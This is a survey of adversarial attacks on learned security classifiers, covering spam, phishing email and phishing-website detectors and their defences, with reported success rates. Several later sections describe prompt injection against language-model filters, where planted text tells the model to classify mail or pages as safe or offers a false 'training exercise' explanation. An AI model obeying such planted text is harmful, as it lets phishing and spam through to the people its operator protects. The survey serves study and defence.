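# Adversarial attacks on security classifiers: which domains have been studied

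## What it means to attack a learned security classifier

A security classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, malware and harmless software, or the owner's face and other people's. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people mislead such programs and how to stop them. Most of the work concerns two kinds of attack, evasion and poisoning. In evasion, the attacker alters an input after training so that the classifier misjudges it. In poisoning, the attacker alters the training data so that the classifier later makes errors. Evaders are often criminals, but a person who reshapes their network traffic so that a censor cannot tell which site they are visiting is also evading a classifier.

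Research on such attacks began with fingerprints and spam. In 2002, Matsumoto and colleagues showed that fake fingerprints made of plastic-like materials could mislead recognition systems. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, and *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) showed how a spammer could attack a filter without seeing inside it. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced a general classification of attacks. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) used the classifier's own mathematics to get malicious PDF files past it.

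Attacks on learned classifiers drew wide attention only in 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make deep networks mislabel photographs. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, Biggio and Roli object that many later papers dated the field to 2014 and rediscovered what security researchers already knew. The image work also introduced its own idea of an attack, a faint change spread over the pixels. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of security classifiers, notes that researchers rarely examine whether the assumptions behind that idea hold for security data.

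### From an object to a decision

A security classifier first converts an email or a program into a list of numbers, called features. For an email, these may record which words occur; for an Android app, which permissions it requests and which system functions it calls. A learned formula then turns the features into a score, and the classifier raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, learns a weight for each feature, multiplies each feature by its weight, and adds the results to get the score.

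Dalvi and colleagues studied a naive Bayes spam filter, which scores a message by adding up a contribution from each word. The contribution is the logarithm of a ratio, how often the word appears in spam divided by how often it appears in legitimate mail. If the contributions add up to 2.9 and the threshold is 2, the filter blocks the message. The spammer can then add a word typical of ordinary correspondence that contributes −1, which lowers the score to 1.9 and lets the message through.

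Operators set the threshold according to the harm that errors cause. An operator who must not lose legitimate mail sets it high to keep the false positive rate (the share of legitimate inputs wrongly flagged) low. But with a high threshold, a spammer doesn't have to lower a message's score as much to get it past the filter.

Training relies on the assumption that future inputs will follow the same distribution as the training examples, which Barreno and colleagues call stationarity. In security, this assumption fails even when nobody is attacking the particular model. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested seven Android malware detectors on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The detectors averaged 80.4 in their first month, but 26.7 over three years without retraining. This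 problem, in which the data change and the training goes out of date, is called concept drift.

Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that an adversary is a different problem from drift. Methods for coping with drift allow for data that changes over time, but not for changes that depend on the classifier. A spammer changes messages in response to what the filter blocks. Regular retraining helps with drift, but it also lets an attacker supply some of the new training data.

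### Goal, knowledge and capability

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks along three axes, using a network intrusion detector as their example. The first is whether the attack influences training or only probes the trained model. The second is whether it targets one particular intrusion or any intrusion that will get through. The third is whether it violates integrity, where an intrusion passes as normal traffic, or availability, where the detector makes so many errors that its owner switches it off.

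Biggio and Roli extended this scheme into the attacker model that most later work uses. It describes attackers by what they want, know and can change. They also added privacy to the goals of integrity and availability, to cover attackers who want information about the model or the people in its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, keeps these goals and adds attacks that exhaust a running system's time and energy. Attacks can be grouped by goal and timing as follows.

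| Goal | Attack on a trained model | Attack on training |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Evasion | Poisoning that lets chosen inputs through, including backdoors |
| Availability | Inputs that consume excessive time or energy | Poisoning that raises the error rate for everybody |
| Privacy | Queries that reveal the model or its training data | No standard attack in Biggio and Roli's scheme |

A backdoor is a poisoning attack that makes the model err only on inputs carrying a mark the attacker has chosen. Unusually, the attacker must control both some of the training data and, later, the input. Researchers have given the attacks in the table very unequal attention. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* describes availability attacks as quite rare in the literature.

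In Biggio and Roli's model, an attacker's knowledge has four components: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. Few real attackers do, but researchers study the white-box case to find out how badly a classifier can fail and to avoid relying on defences that work only if their design stays secret. A black-box attacker has at most the classifier's outputs. Many studies fall between the two, typically with an attacker who knows the features but not the parameters.

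Biggio and Roli doubt that anybody attacks with no knowledge of the classifier. The attacker must have at least some idea of what kind of evidence it uses. For example, if a detector only watches programs run, an attacker gains nothing by adding unexecuted code to a malicious program.

### Evasion as a search for the cheapest change

Call the original input x and the altered one x′. Let s be the classifier's score, t its threshold and c(x, x′) the cost of the change to the evader. The evader's problem is then:

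minimise c(x, x′), subject to s(x′) < t, where x′ still does the job of x.

Dalvi and colleagues gave the first version of this in 2004, under the name "minimum cost camouflage". Each change to a feature has a cost and lowers the score by some amount, and the spammer wants the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score to the threshold. If that set costs more than a delivered message is worth, the rational choice is to leave the message alone, since an email altered so much that it no longer sells anything is useless. A defender can therefore succeed by raising the cost of evasion above the value of a delivered message, even if evasion remains possible.

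Their calculation assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption and asked how close an evader could come to the lowest possible cost by sending test messages and watching which ones the filter blocked.

Biggio and Roli argue that, for judging security, it is better to reverse the formula by fixing a budget B for the change and minimizing the score within it.

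minimise s(x′), subject to c(x, x′) ≤ B, where x′ still does the job of x.

An input that barely crosses the decision threshold shows how sensitive a model is, but a real evader would rather cross it by a margin, particularly with imperfect knowledge of the target. Repeating the test with increasing attack budgets gives a curve of detection against attack strength. Two classifiers with equal accuracy on ordinary data can have very different curves.

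### Four ways of finding the change

Gradient attacks need white-box access, or a substitute for it. The gradient is how much the score would rise or fall for a small change in each feature. The evader takes a step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, moves the result back inside the permitted limits if necessary, and repeats. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of attacks on PDF malware detectors, reports that injecting fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade a linear detector. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files against a non-linear PDF detector, and they credited the non-linearity. Biggio and Roli describe this as a mistake, because gradient attacks then defeated non-linear detectors too. The earlier test had used an attack suited to linear models, so its low success rate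 reflected the weakness of the attack. Some classifiers, such as those built from decision trees, have no usable gradient, so evaders need one of the other methods.

In a score-based attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model but receives a numerical score for each input they submit. They can change the input, resubmit it and see whether the score fell, using the results to estimate the gradient or simply to search for a version that evades detection. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) ran one such search, MalGuise, against a Windows malware detector. MalGuise tries alterations that leave the program's behaviour intact, keeps the one with the best score and builds on it. Score-based attacks depend heavily on having the target's true scores. McFadden and colleagues tested two of them on Android malware detectors, using scores from a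 stand-in model and only yes-or-no answers from the real target. The attacks evaded detection 61.5% and 56.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for changes chosen at random.

Label-only attacks use only the classifier's decision. Lowd and Meek's method starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and changes the first into the second one feature at a time. When a change flips the label, the attacker knows that feature matters and uses further queries to measure the other features against it. For linear filters with yes-or-no features, where all changes count equally, Lowd and Meek proved that a manageable number of queries finds an evasion with at most twice the minimum number of changes. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the first label-only attack on deep networks needed more than 100,000 queries,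 and that later attacks cut that number by a factor of between ten and a thousand.

They also argue that researchers should count flagged queries instead of all queries. A query that a security system flags can get the evader's account suspended, while an unflagged one has almost no consequence. In the attacks they measured on image classifiers, between 50% and 84% of queries were flagged. The most efficient attack used a median of 328 queries, 244 of them flagged, which is far more than a platform that suspends repeat offenders would allow. Their stealthier versions reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though the stealthiest of one group needed hundreds of times more unflagged queries.

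Transfer attacks can avoid querying the target. The attacker trains a surrogate model on similar data, uses full knowledge of the surrogate to make adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a classifier misjudge them), and then tries them on the target. This works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries, and it works less well the more the models differ. In McFadden and colleagues' experiments, 59.4% of the altered apps also evaded the target when the surrogate differed from it only in training data, and 41.3% did when the design, features and training period all differed.

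McFadden and colleagues had more success by transferring a method instead of finished samples. Their program learned on the surrogate, by trial and error, which change to make next and when to submit the app. It could then query the real target up to twenty times per app, receiving only a label each time. Across 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target, it succeeded on 78.8% of apps, compared with 43.3% for ready-made samples. All these rates refer to malware that every detector had caught in its original form, and they depend on the one fixed set of changes that was permitted.

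### From feature space to problem space

Everything so far has treated x′ as a list of numbers the attacker can edit. Researchers call the set of such lists the feature space, and the emails, programs, faces and packets themselves the problem space. For images the two are nearly the same, because each pixel is a feature and an attacker can set it to any value and still have an image. But changing one instruction in a program may make it crash. Even when a change wouldn't break the program, the attacker may be unable to make it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) gives the example that ready-made tools can add sections to a Windows program, but removing its links to system libraries requires the source code, which someone renting malware from its developer may not have.

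The mapping from object to features usually cannot run backwards. Many programs share one feature list, and many feature lists belong to no working program. An evader who has computed an ideal set of numbers still has to find an object that produces them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four conditions that such an object must meet:

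- The evader must be able to make the change with the transformations available, which for malware often means adding code and never removing any.
- The object must keep its meaning. Malware must still do its damage, and since no general procedure can prove two programs equivalent, researchers check this with a set of tests.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive preprocessing, the ordinary clean-up that happens before or beside the classifier. One earlier attack added permissions to Android apps that the apps never used; a simple check for unused permissions undoes it.

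Meeting these conditions changes more than the evader intended. To add one call to a system function, a programmer must also supply its parameters and import its dependencies, and each addition may count as a feature. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If x is the original feature list, δ the change the evader wanted and η the side effects, the classifier receives x + δ + η. The side effects may help or hurt the evasion, and for software the evader generally cannot calculate them in advance.

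An attack on the real object can exist only if an attack exists in feature space under the corresponding limits, so an exhaustive search of feature space that finds no attack rules out a real one. A successful attack in feature space guarantees a real attack only if the evader also has transformations that can produce every permitted change to the features exactly, which is roughly true of images and rarely true of programs. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on industrial intrusion detection, concludes that success rates measured in feature space systematically overstate what attackers can achieve in practice.

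In Li and colleagues' tests, a gradient attack on the feature list defeated their undefended Windows detector every time, while MalGuise, which had to produce working programs, succeeded in 13% of cases. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the gradient attack also used full knowledge of the model, while MalGuise used only its scores. Even so, a reader who saw only the first rate would badly misjudge the detector.

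### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is adversarial training: the defender attacks the model, adds the successful adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels, and trains again. Formally, the defender looks for model parameters that minimise the average error when, for every training example, the attacker has picked the worst permitted change:

minimise over the parameters: the average over all examples of [the maximum error over permitted changes].

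An estimate of the inner maximum is only as good as the attack used to find it. McFadden and colleagues hardened seven detectors over fifteen rounds with their own attack. White-box attackers then succeeded 9.9% of the time with that attack and 16.3% of the time with a greedy one. When training instead used the greedy attack, which kept producing similar examples, McFadden and colleagues' attack still succeeded 62.4% of the time.

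The defence's greatest weakness is its dependence on the "permitted changes" in the formula. In a second experiment, the defenders trained against half of the available code fragments. Attackers succeeded 8.7% of the time when restricted to the same half and 91.3% of the time with the full set. Li and colleagues found a similar dependence when they trained a detector against either the feature-space attack or altered programs, as training against one gave no protection against the other.

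Hardening can also reduce performance on ordinary data. It lowered the first-month F1 of McFadden and colleagues' detectors from 80.4 to 74.8, although the hardened versions held up slightly better over three years. In the Windows experiments, a light form of training cut MalGuise's success rate from 13% to 5.1% with almost no loss in detection. A heavier form cut it to 3.2%, but malware detection dropped by 32 to 44% and training took about 77 times as much computation.

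## Changing messages to pass spam filters

Spammers have more freedom than most attackers trying to evade a classifier. They can reword an email without breaking it, and they can open an account, as anybody can, to receive test messages. Their main limit is that the recipient must still understand the message and want what it offers.

### Scoring a message word by word

Besides the contributions of the individual words, a naive Bayes filter's full score includes a term for how common spam is overall:

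score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum over all words of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

Here P(word | spam) is the probability that a spam message contains the word. The filter is "naive" because it treats words as independent, so a word counts the same no matter which words surround it.

Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, which makes the first term 0, and the threshold is also 0. A message contains three spam words that score 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2. The total is 4.7, which with natural logarithms means odds of about 110 to 1 that the message is spam, so the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds innocent words that score −0.6 each, which means they are about 1.8 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Seven of these words lower the total to 0.5, which is still above the threshold, but an eighth lowers it to −0.1 and the message passes.

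The message still contains all three spam words, so the offer is unchanged. The innocent words can go at the bottom, where few recipients will read them.

### A filter that expects the spammer's reply

Dalvi and colleagues worked out the cheapest disguise for a message as one half of a game. In the other half, the filter assumes that spammers use that disguise. For each incoming message x′, it considers which spam messages a spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

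P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would send as x′

A message that barely passes the ordinary filter because it contains a few very innocent words now becomes suspect, since many different spam messages would look like it once disguised.

The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the same list. The spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The game-aware filter missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the game-aware one missed 164.

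When spammers added words, the game-aware filter also raised no false alarms, while the ordinary one raised two. This is because the game-aware filter assumes that a spammer who plays the game perfectly will disguise spam whenever it is worth the effort, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate. Taken literally, the formula would therefore let through such a message from a spammer who hadn't tried to disguise it.

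Dalvi and colleagues also had the spammers and the filter respond to each other over repeated rounds, and the two never reached a stable state. Spammers overused the words most typical of legitimate mail, so the next filter treated those words as signs of spam. The spammers then stopped using them, the words became signs of legitimate mail again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

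The game requires each side to know the other's costs, and the spammer to know exactly how the filter works. Lowd and Meek thought it unrealistic for a spammer to know this much, and tested spammers who knew less.

### Adding innocent words

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek attacked a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, both trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters give each word a weight, but the maximum entropy filter chooses its weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Each had a false positive rate of 10%, though some of the false positives were messages that users had mislabelled. Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer must add to get half of the blocked spam through.

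A spammer without access to the filter has to guess which words to add to a message. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers were already padding their mail with them. Common English words worked, but it usually took about a thousand or more. The best choice was words that are frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam, which anyone can find by counting words in public collections. With the best collection for each filter, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. News articles were the best source against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where 735 words were needed.

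A spammer who can send test messages does much better. As in Lowd and Meek's label-only attack, the spammer finds two messages that differ by one word, one blocked and one let through, and then adds dictionary words one at a time to the blocked one. Any word that gets the message through is a good word. A longer version ranks the good words and keeps the strongest.

| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages) |
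|---|---|---|
| Best guess from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam, but nine words were enough to defeat it. It relied on a few words with very large weights, so a spammer who found those words needed few others. Whether it is worth sending some 60,000 test messages depends on the target. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered, but thought even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

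The only defence Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining, an early form of adversarial training. Attacks that added as many as 100 words cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on 5,000 messages that included the altered spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. This result depends on their stated assumption that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

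### Image spam, 2005 to 2007

Around 2005, spammers began putting their sales text into a picture and leaving the body of the email empty or full of harmless filler, so filters that scored words had no sales text to score. By the winter of 2006–07, security companies estimated that these emails made up between a quarter and a half of all spam.

Defenders first kept fingerprints of known spam pictures. Spammers responded by changing a few pixels, the border or the colours in every copy, which gave each one a new fingerprint. Defenders then used optical character recognition to extract the text from pictures so that word filters could check it. Spammers tilted and warped the letters and drew them over speckled backgrounds, much as websites did in CAPTCHA puzzles to keep out bots. Defenders then trained classifiers that ignored the words and judged the picture by its colours, edges and file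 properties, since a noisy picture of text looks quite different from an ordinary photograph.

Image spam declined during 2007, and some spammers switched to PDF attachments. It isn't clear how much filters contributed to the decline. Images also made each message larger and slower to send, and the distortion that defeated character recognition made the advertisement harder for customers to read.

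### Copying Proofpoint's scoring model

Lowd and Meek's spammer learns only whether a message got through, but Proofpoint's email protection system also revealed its numerical scores. In 2019, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers found that the system wrote these scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. They trained a surrogate model on the scores, used it offline to learn which words improved a message's score, and then wrote emails that the real system scored more favourably.

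The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists this weakness as CVE-2019-20634, affecting versions up to 8 September 2019. It arose because Proofpoint had exposed the filter's scores, not from the usual kind of programming error. With enough scores, an outsider can approximate the model that produced them. The case shows that outsiders could copy a commercial filter well enough to mislead it, but the entry does not report how often the resulting emails got through.

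### Misspellings and synonyms against newer filters

Many later filters represent words by their meaning. Word2Vec, for example, assigns each word a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. A filter can average the lists for all the words in an email and classify the result. This makes it harder to evade the filter with unusual synonyms, but misspellings can still work. If a misspelt word did not appear in the training data, it has no list and the filter skips it. Changing one letter can therefore remove a word that signals spam from the calculation, while a person can still read it easily.

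Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, trained five kinds of classifier and attacked them with 498 phishing emails, using software that had full access to the models. An attack that inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced characters succeeded against 97% of the emails that a logistic regression filter had originally caught and 69% of those that a small neural network had caught. But it misspelt an average of 30% of the words when attacking the logistic regression filter and 27% when attacking the neural network. A gentler attack that imitated ordinary typing errors succeeded only 8% and 6% of the time, respectively.

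They tested one defence, text normalisation, which means cleaning up a message before classifying it. They corrected spelling and split words that had been run together. With this cleaning, the logistic regression filter caught 94% of the emails that had evaded it, compared with 16% under ordinary cleaning. The neural network's figure rose from 18% to 89%. The gains were smaller against a third attack, which also used lookalike characters. There, the neural network's figure rose from 42% to 63%. One classifier, a support vector machine, did worse with normalisation under two of the four attacks.

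These gains are probably too optimistic, since the attacking software didn't take the spelling correction into account. A spammer who knows about the correction can look for misspellings that it fails to repair or "corrects" into a harmless word. Normalisation also slightly lowered the best classifier's F1 on later, ordinary emails, from 86.6 to 84.4. All the legitimate mail came from one company, Enron, and was written before 2003, while most of the phishing was much more recent, so some of the classifiers' accuracy may come from telling the two archives apart.

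Kulal and colleagues also describe two studies from 2023. In one, replacing words with harmless synonyms reduced the accuracy of neural spam filters by more than 15%. In the other, adversarial training raised the F1 of a phishing classifier from 86.2 to 91.7. That classifier was built on BERT, a neural network that interprets each word in its context. If text filters behave like the malware detectors that McFadden and colleagues hardened, the gain from adversarial training will be smaller against kinds of changes that the training didn't include.

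### Rewriting by language models

A language model can rewrite the whole message, leaving no misspellings to correct, but simple polishing achieves little against filters that are also language models. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 189 phishing emails that GPT-4o had rephrased in professional business English. GPT-4o missed 4.2%, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7%, and Grok-3 missed none. Grok-3 missed none because it flags too many emails in general. In another of the paper's tests, it flagged 24% of legitimate English emails, too many for any company to use it as a filter, compared with 10% for GPT-4o and 2.4% for Claude.

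The effect on conventional detectors depends on how freely the model rewrites the message. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways, including mostly swapping in synonyms and letting a language model rephrase them freely. They scored ten detectors on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Some detectors scored much lower on the free rewrites than on the synonym versions. The strongest academic detector, SecureNet, fell from 0.74 to 0.46, and another, ScamLLM, fell from 0.57 to 0.01. But SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, improved from 0.23 to 0.42.

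The freely rewritten messages that the two best detectors missed were 36 to 38 percentage points less likely to mention a login or an account than those they caught. The rewriting kept each message's purpose but removed the stock phrases that detectors had learned to associate with phishing.

Detection rates also depend on which language model writes the phishing. When the models were given the same instructions, SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing that a DeepSeek model wrote, while a detector built from decision trees caught 87.8% of it. Chen and colleagues also found that nine of the ten detectors did worse on machine-written phishing than on human-written phishing. This is weaker evidence, because the two sets came from different collections and other differences between them may have affected the results.

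Rewriting a message is far more effective when the evader can try again. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of several language models that rewrites messages to get past a filter, which is also a language model. One model explains why the filter flagged the message, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the message, and a fourth checks that the meaning has survived. If the new version fails, the loop starts again, up to eight times.

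This method succeeded on 52% of the spam text messages that GPT-4o had originally caught and 64% of those that Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta, had caught. An older method that used typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrase succeeded 1% of the time or less. When GPT-4o rewrote messages to evade Llama, with access only to Llama's labels, it succeeded 53% of the time.

A simpler version of the loop, in which one model does the rewriting without the explanations, reached 74% against Llama. That figure is misleading because Sultana and colleagues found that many of the rewritten messages were only fragments of the originals, and a spammer earns nothing from a message that has lost its offer. These fragments had still passed the model-based check for meaning.

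With GPT-4o, the full loop cost about seven cents per message and the simple one cost about a cent and a half. That is expensive for bulk spam, unless the spammer sends one rewritten text to many people, but it is trivial for a phishing email aimed at a company's accounts department. All these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones are now available for both filtering and rewriting mail.

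### Instructions hidden in the message

Spam filters built on language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, which older filters are not. The model receives both the operator's instructions and the email as text, so a spammer can include instructions in the email telling the model to classify it as safe. Microsoft (2025) notes that this risk exists whenever an attacker controls part of the input to a model that follows instructions, and that a plain text file is enough for an attack.

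The success of injection attacks depends heavily on the model. In Sultana and colleagues' tests on two spam collections, an existing attack succeeded 38% and 67% of the time against Llama-3-70B, but 0% and 0.7% against GPT-4o. They attribute the difference to OpenAI having trained GPT-4o to prioritize the operator's instructions over anything in the user's text, while Llama treated both as one stream.

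Hasan and colleagues also found low miss rates. They added six kinds of injected instruction to their 189 rephrased phishing emails, making 1,134 test cases. GPT-4o missed 1.1%, Grok-3 missed 1.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 missed 2.9%. Without any injection, GPT-4o had missed 4.2% of the rephrased emails and Claude had missed 12.7%. An instruction to approve the message may have made it look more suspicious.

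In a second test, they added one such instruction to 1,000 phishing emails. The rates were 12.3% for Grok-3, 4.2% for GPT-4o and 1.3% for Claude, which was higher than in the first test for two of the models. But the models would apparently have missed some of these emails even without the instruction. Grok-3's accuracy was only 88% on the set the emails came from, so the instruction may have added little or nothing to its 12.3%.

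The evidence so far suggests that the right training reduces crude injection from a serious threat to a minor one. Neither study tested injections that an evader had refined over many attempts against the filter, the way Sultana and colleagues refined their rewritten messages.

### Invisible characters at scale

One way attackers hide injected instructions from people is to write them in characters that software can read but screens don't display. Security researchers call this ASCII smuggling, and it became well known in 2025 through work on AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported on 3 September that spammers had adopted the same characters for the older purpose of getting past spam filters.

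Microsoft's researchers wrote a rule to find emails with hidden instructions for AI systems. At first it mostly matched emails containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which include the same invisible characters used to hide the instructions. After the researchers excluded the flags, the remaining matches were mostly test messages and traces left by other security products. The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

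The messages they examined advertised business loans and credit lines and contained no hidden instructions. The spammers had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding". This works like a misspelling, except that the recipient sees the normal word. A filter that searches for "funding" doesn't find it, and one that breaks text into familiar pieces gets "fun" and "ding" with the invisible character between them.

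In the first weeks, the senders sent between 1 million and 2.37 million messages per weekday, with the peak on 26 February, and almost none at weekends. Volumes were about 80% lower by late March and dropped sharply after 15 May. The senders used hundreds of disposable domains named with the same few financial words. They sent the mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform whose good reputation made the messages harder to block by origin.

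Microsoft says its filter flagged over 99% of the messages using parts that did not depend on spotting the characters. These parts look at the reputation of senders, links and domains, check whether the sender is genuine, and run several classifiers. The filter can also take a picture of the message and read the text from it using character recognition, which defenders once used against image spam. On the busiest day, though, 1% of the messages would have been about 23,700. Microsoft's figures cover only its own customers and don't measure how well the trick worked against filters with fewer layers.

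ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that it had tested the technique against its own moderation system, which gave messages the same verdict with or without the invisible characters and treated heavy use of them as suspicious. Microsoft advises other operators to strip these characters before passing the text to any classifier, and to treat their presence as evidence of spam. Ordinary mail almost never contains them except in the flags, so they are a good way to identify spam.

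The security company Fortra had described the same loan campaign before the invisible characters appeared, and the campaign continued after the spammers stopped using them.

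## Phishing websites and what attackers do to deployed detectors

A phishing email usually leads to a website that imitates a bank, a shop or an email provider and asks the visitor to log in. A detector that inspects websites can therefore stop an attack even after a spam filter has missed the email. The attacker builds the whole site and can change any part of it, as long as visitors still mistake it for the real one. Some companies that run these detectors have let researchers study the phishing pages they had difficulty detecting.

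### What the detectors read

Browsers check addresses against blocklists of known phishing sites. Blocklists raise almost no false alarms, but they miss new sites, so security companies add classifiers that examine the site itself.

| What the classifier reads | What the site's owner can change | What limits the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Almost any part of it | The site can't use the real brand's domain |
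| Page code | Almost everything, often with no visible effect | The login form must still work |
| Rendered image | Layout, colours, background and timing | Visitors must still trust the page |
| Logo | Font, shape, size and position | Visitors must still recognise the brand |

Changes to the address and the code cost the owner least, because few visitors notice them. Hao, Diwan and colleagues (2024), in *It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me*, point to earlier studies that evaded such detectors by altering just a few features. Many newer detectors therefore rely on what the visitor sees, usually the logo. They keep a list of logos from popular brands and apply a rule with two conditions:

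flag the page if its logo's highest similarity to any listed logo is at least t, and the page's domain does not belong to that brand

A neural network turns each logo into a list of numbers, and the similarity score measures how closely two lists agree. A page that matches no brand on the detector's list passes, since it probably belongs to a legitimate company that isn't listed. An attacker therefore needs a logo that people recognise but the network fails to match. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fake Facebook page that the detector Phishpedia missed because it scored the logo at 0.78, below the threshold of 0.83. PhishIntention, which also reads the text inside a logo, scored it at 0.92.

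Ji and colleagues tested detectors including PhishIntention and Phishpedia on 451,514 real phishing pages. Even with an updated logo list, PhishIntention caught only 53% of them, though it raised no false alarms on 2,500 snapshots of legitimate sites. Phishpedia caught 70% but flagged 16% of the legitimate snapshots. Many of the missed pages imitated brands that weren't on the list, so the attackers didn't need evasion techniques to get those pages past the detectors.

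### Attacks on logos and screenshots

Hao and colleagues redrew logos to keep their general look but no longer match the detector's list. For logos made of text, they searched for similar fonts, and for 11 of 15 brands, more than 100 fonts got a page past PhishIntention. For logos with a picture, they trained an image generator to stay close to the brand's style while moving away from the listed logos in the detector's feature space. This attack was white-box, but it transferred well. For 17 of 18 brands, 80% to 100% of the logos made against PhishIntention also evaded Phishpedia.

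The altered logos made visitors slightly more suspicious. In a test, 150 participants recognised 59% of the altered phishing pages and 45% of the unaltered ones. An attacker would probably accept this, because visitors never see a page that the detector blocks.

The attack in *I can't recognize (yet)*, by Yuan, Rado and colleagues, requires no knowledge of the model. A visual detector takes a screenshot soon after opening a page, often before an average page has finished loading. The attack makes the logo appear gradually, so that the screenshot captures only part of it. With a quarter of the logo visible or none, PhishIntention and Phishpedia went from detecting all 24 test pages to none. PhishLLM, which uses a language model to identify the brand, still detected about 30%. A detector that compares whole screenshots withstood the hidden logos, but Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a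 quirk that attackers could easily work around.

Twenty-four pages is a small sample, and all the detectors were research systems. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a widely used detector, the image classifier that Google had added to Chrome, and reported that their altered pages bypassed it completely.

Ji and colleagues compared simple changes to a logo with computed ones. They placed genuine pages from 110 brands under lookalike addresses, and the detector Phishpedia flagged 68% of them. Switching the logo's text between upper and lower case lowered detection to 36%, and removing the logo lowered it to 11%. Three standard gradient attacks, which add faint noise to the logo, lowered it only to between 58% and 61%. Hao and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger computed attack would lower detection further, but it would take more work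 than deleting an image.

### Detectors built on multimodal models

A multimodal model accepts both text and images, so a detector built on one can read a page's address, code and screenshot together. It doesn't need a list of known logos, but because the attacker writes everything it reads, it is open to prompt injection, in which text on the page acts as instructions to the model. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) built imitation login pages for ten brands, then made 2,000 versions by hiding one of 25 messages in one of eight places on each page. All four models they tested had recognised every page as phishing before they added the messages.

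The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model classified the page as safe, refused to answer or gave an answer in the wrong format, because any of these would disrupt an automated system. They compared a minimal prompt, a detailed prompt and their own defence, which marks page content as untrusted, supplies the brand's genuine domains and checks the format of the answer. They also added hidden messages to 25 real phishing sites to create 225 more test pages.

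| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | With the defence | Real sites, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 25.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 20.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 48.0% |

These rates are much higher than those for GPT-4o and Claude on phishing emails with injected instructions. The broader definition of success explains part of the difference, but the kind of message also matters. The most effective messages gave the model a false explanation, such as that the page belonged to a training exercise. With the minimal prompt, they succeeded against GPT-5 58.3% of the time. Training a model to ignore injected instructions may not help much against messages that offer a plausible explanation instead.

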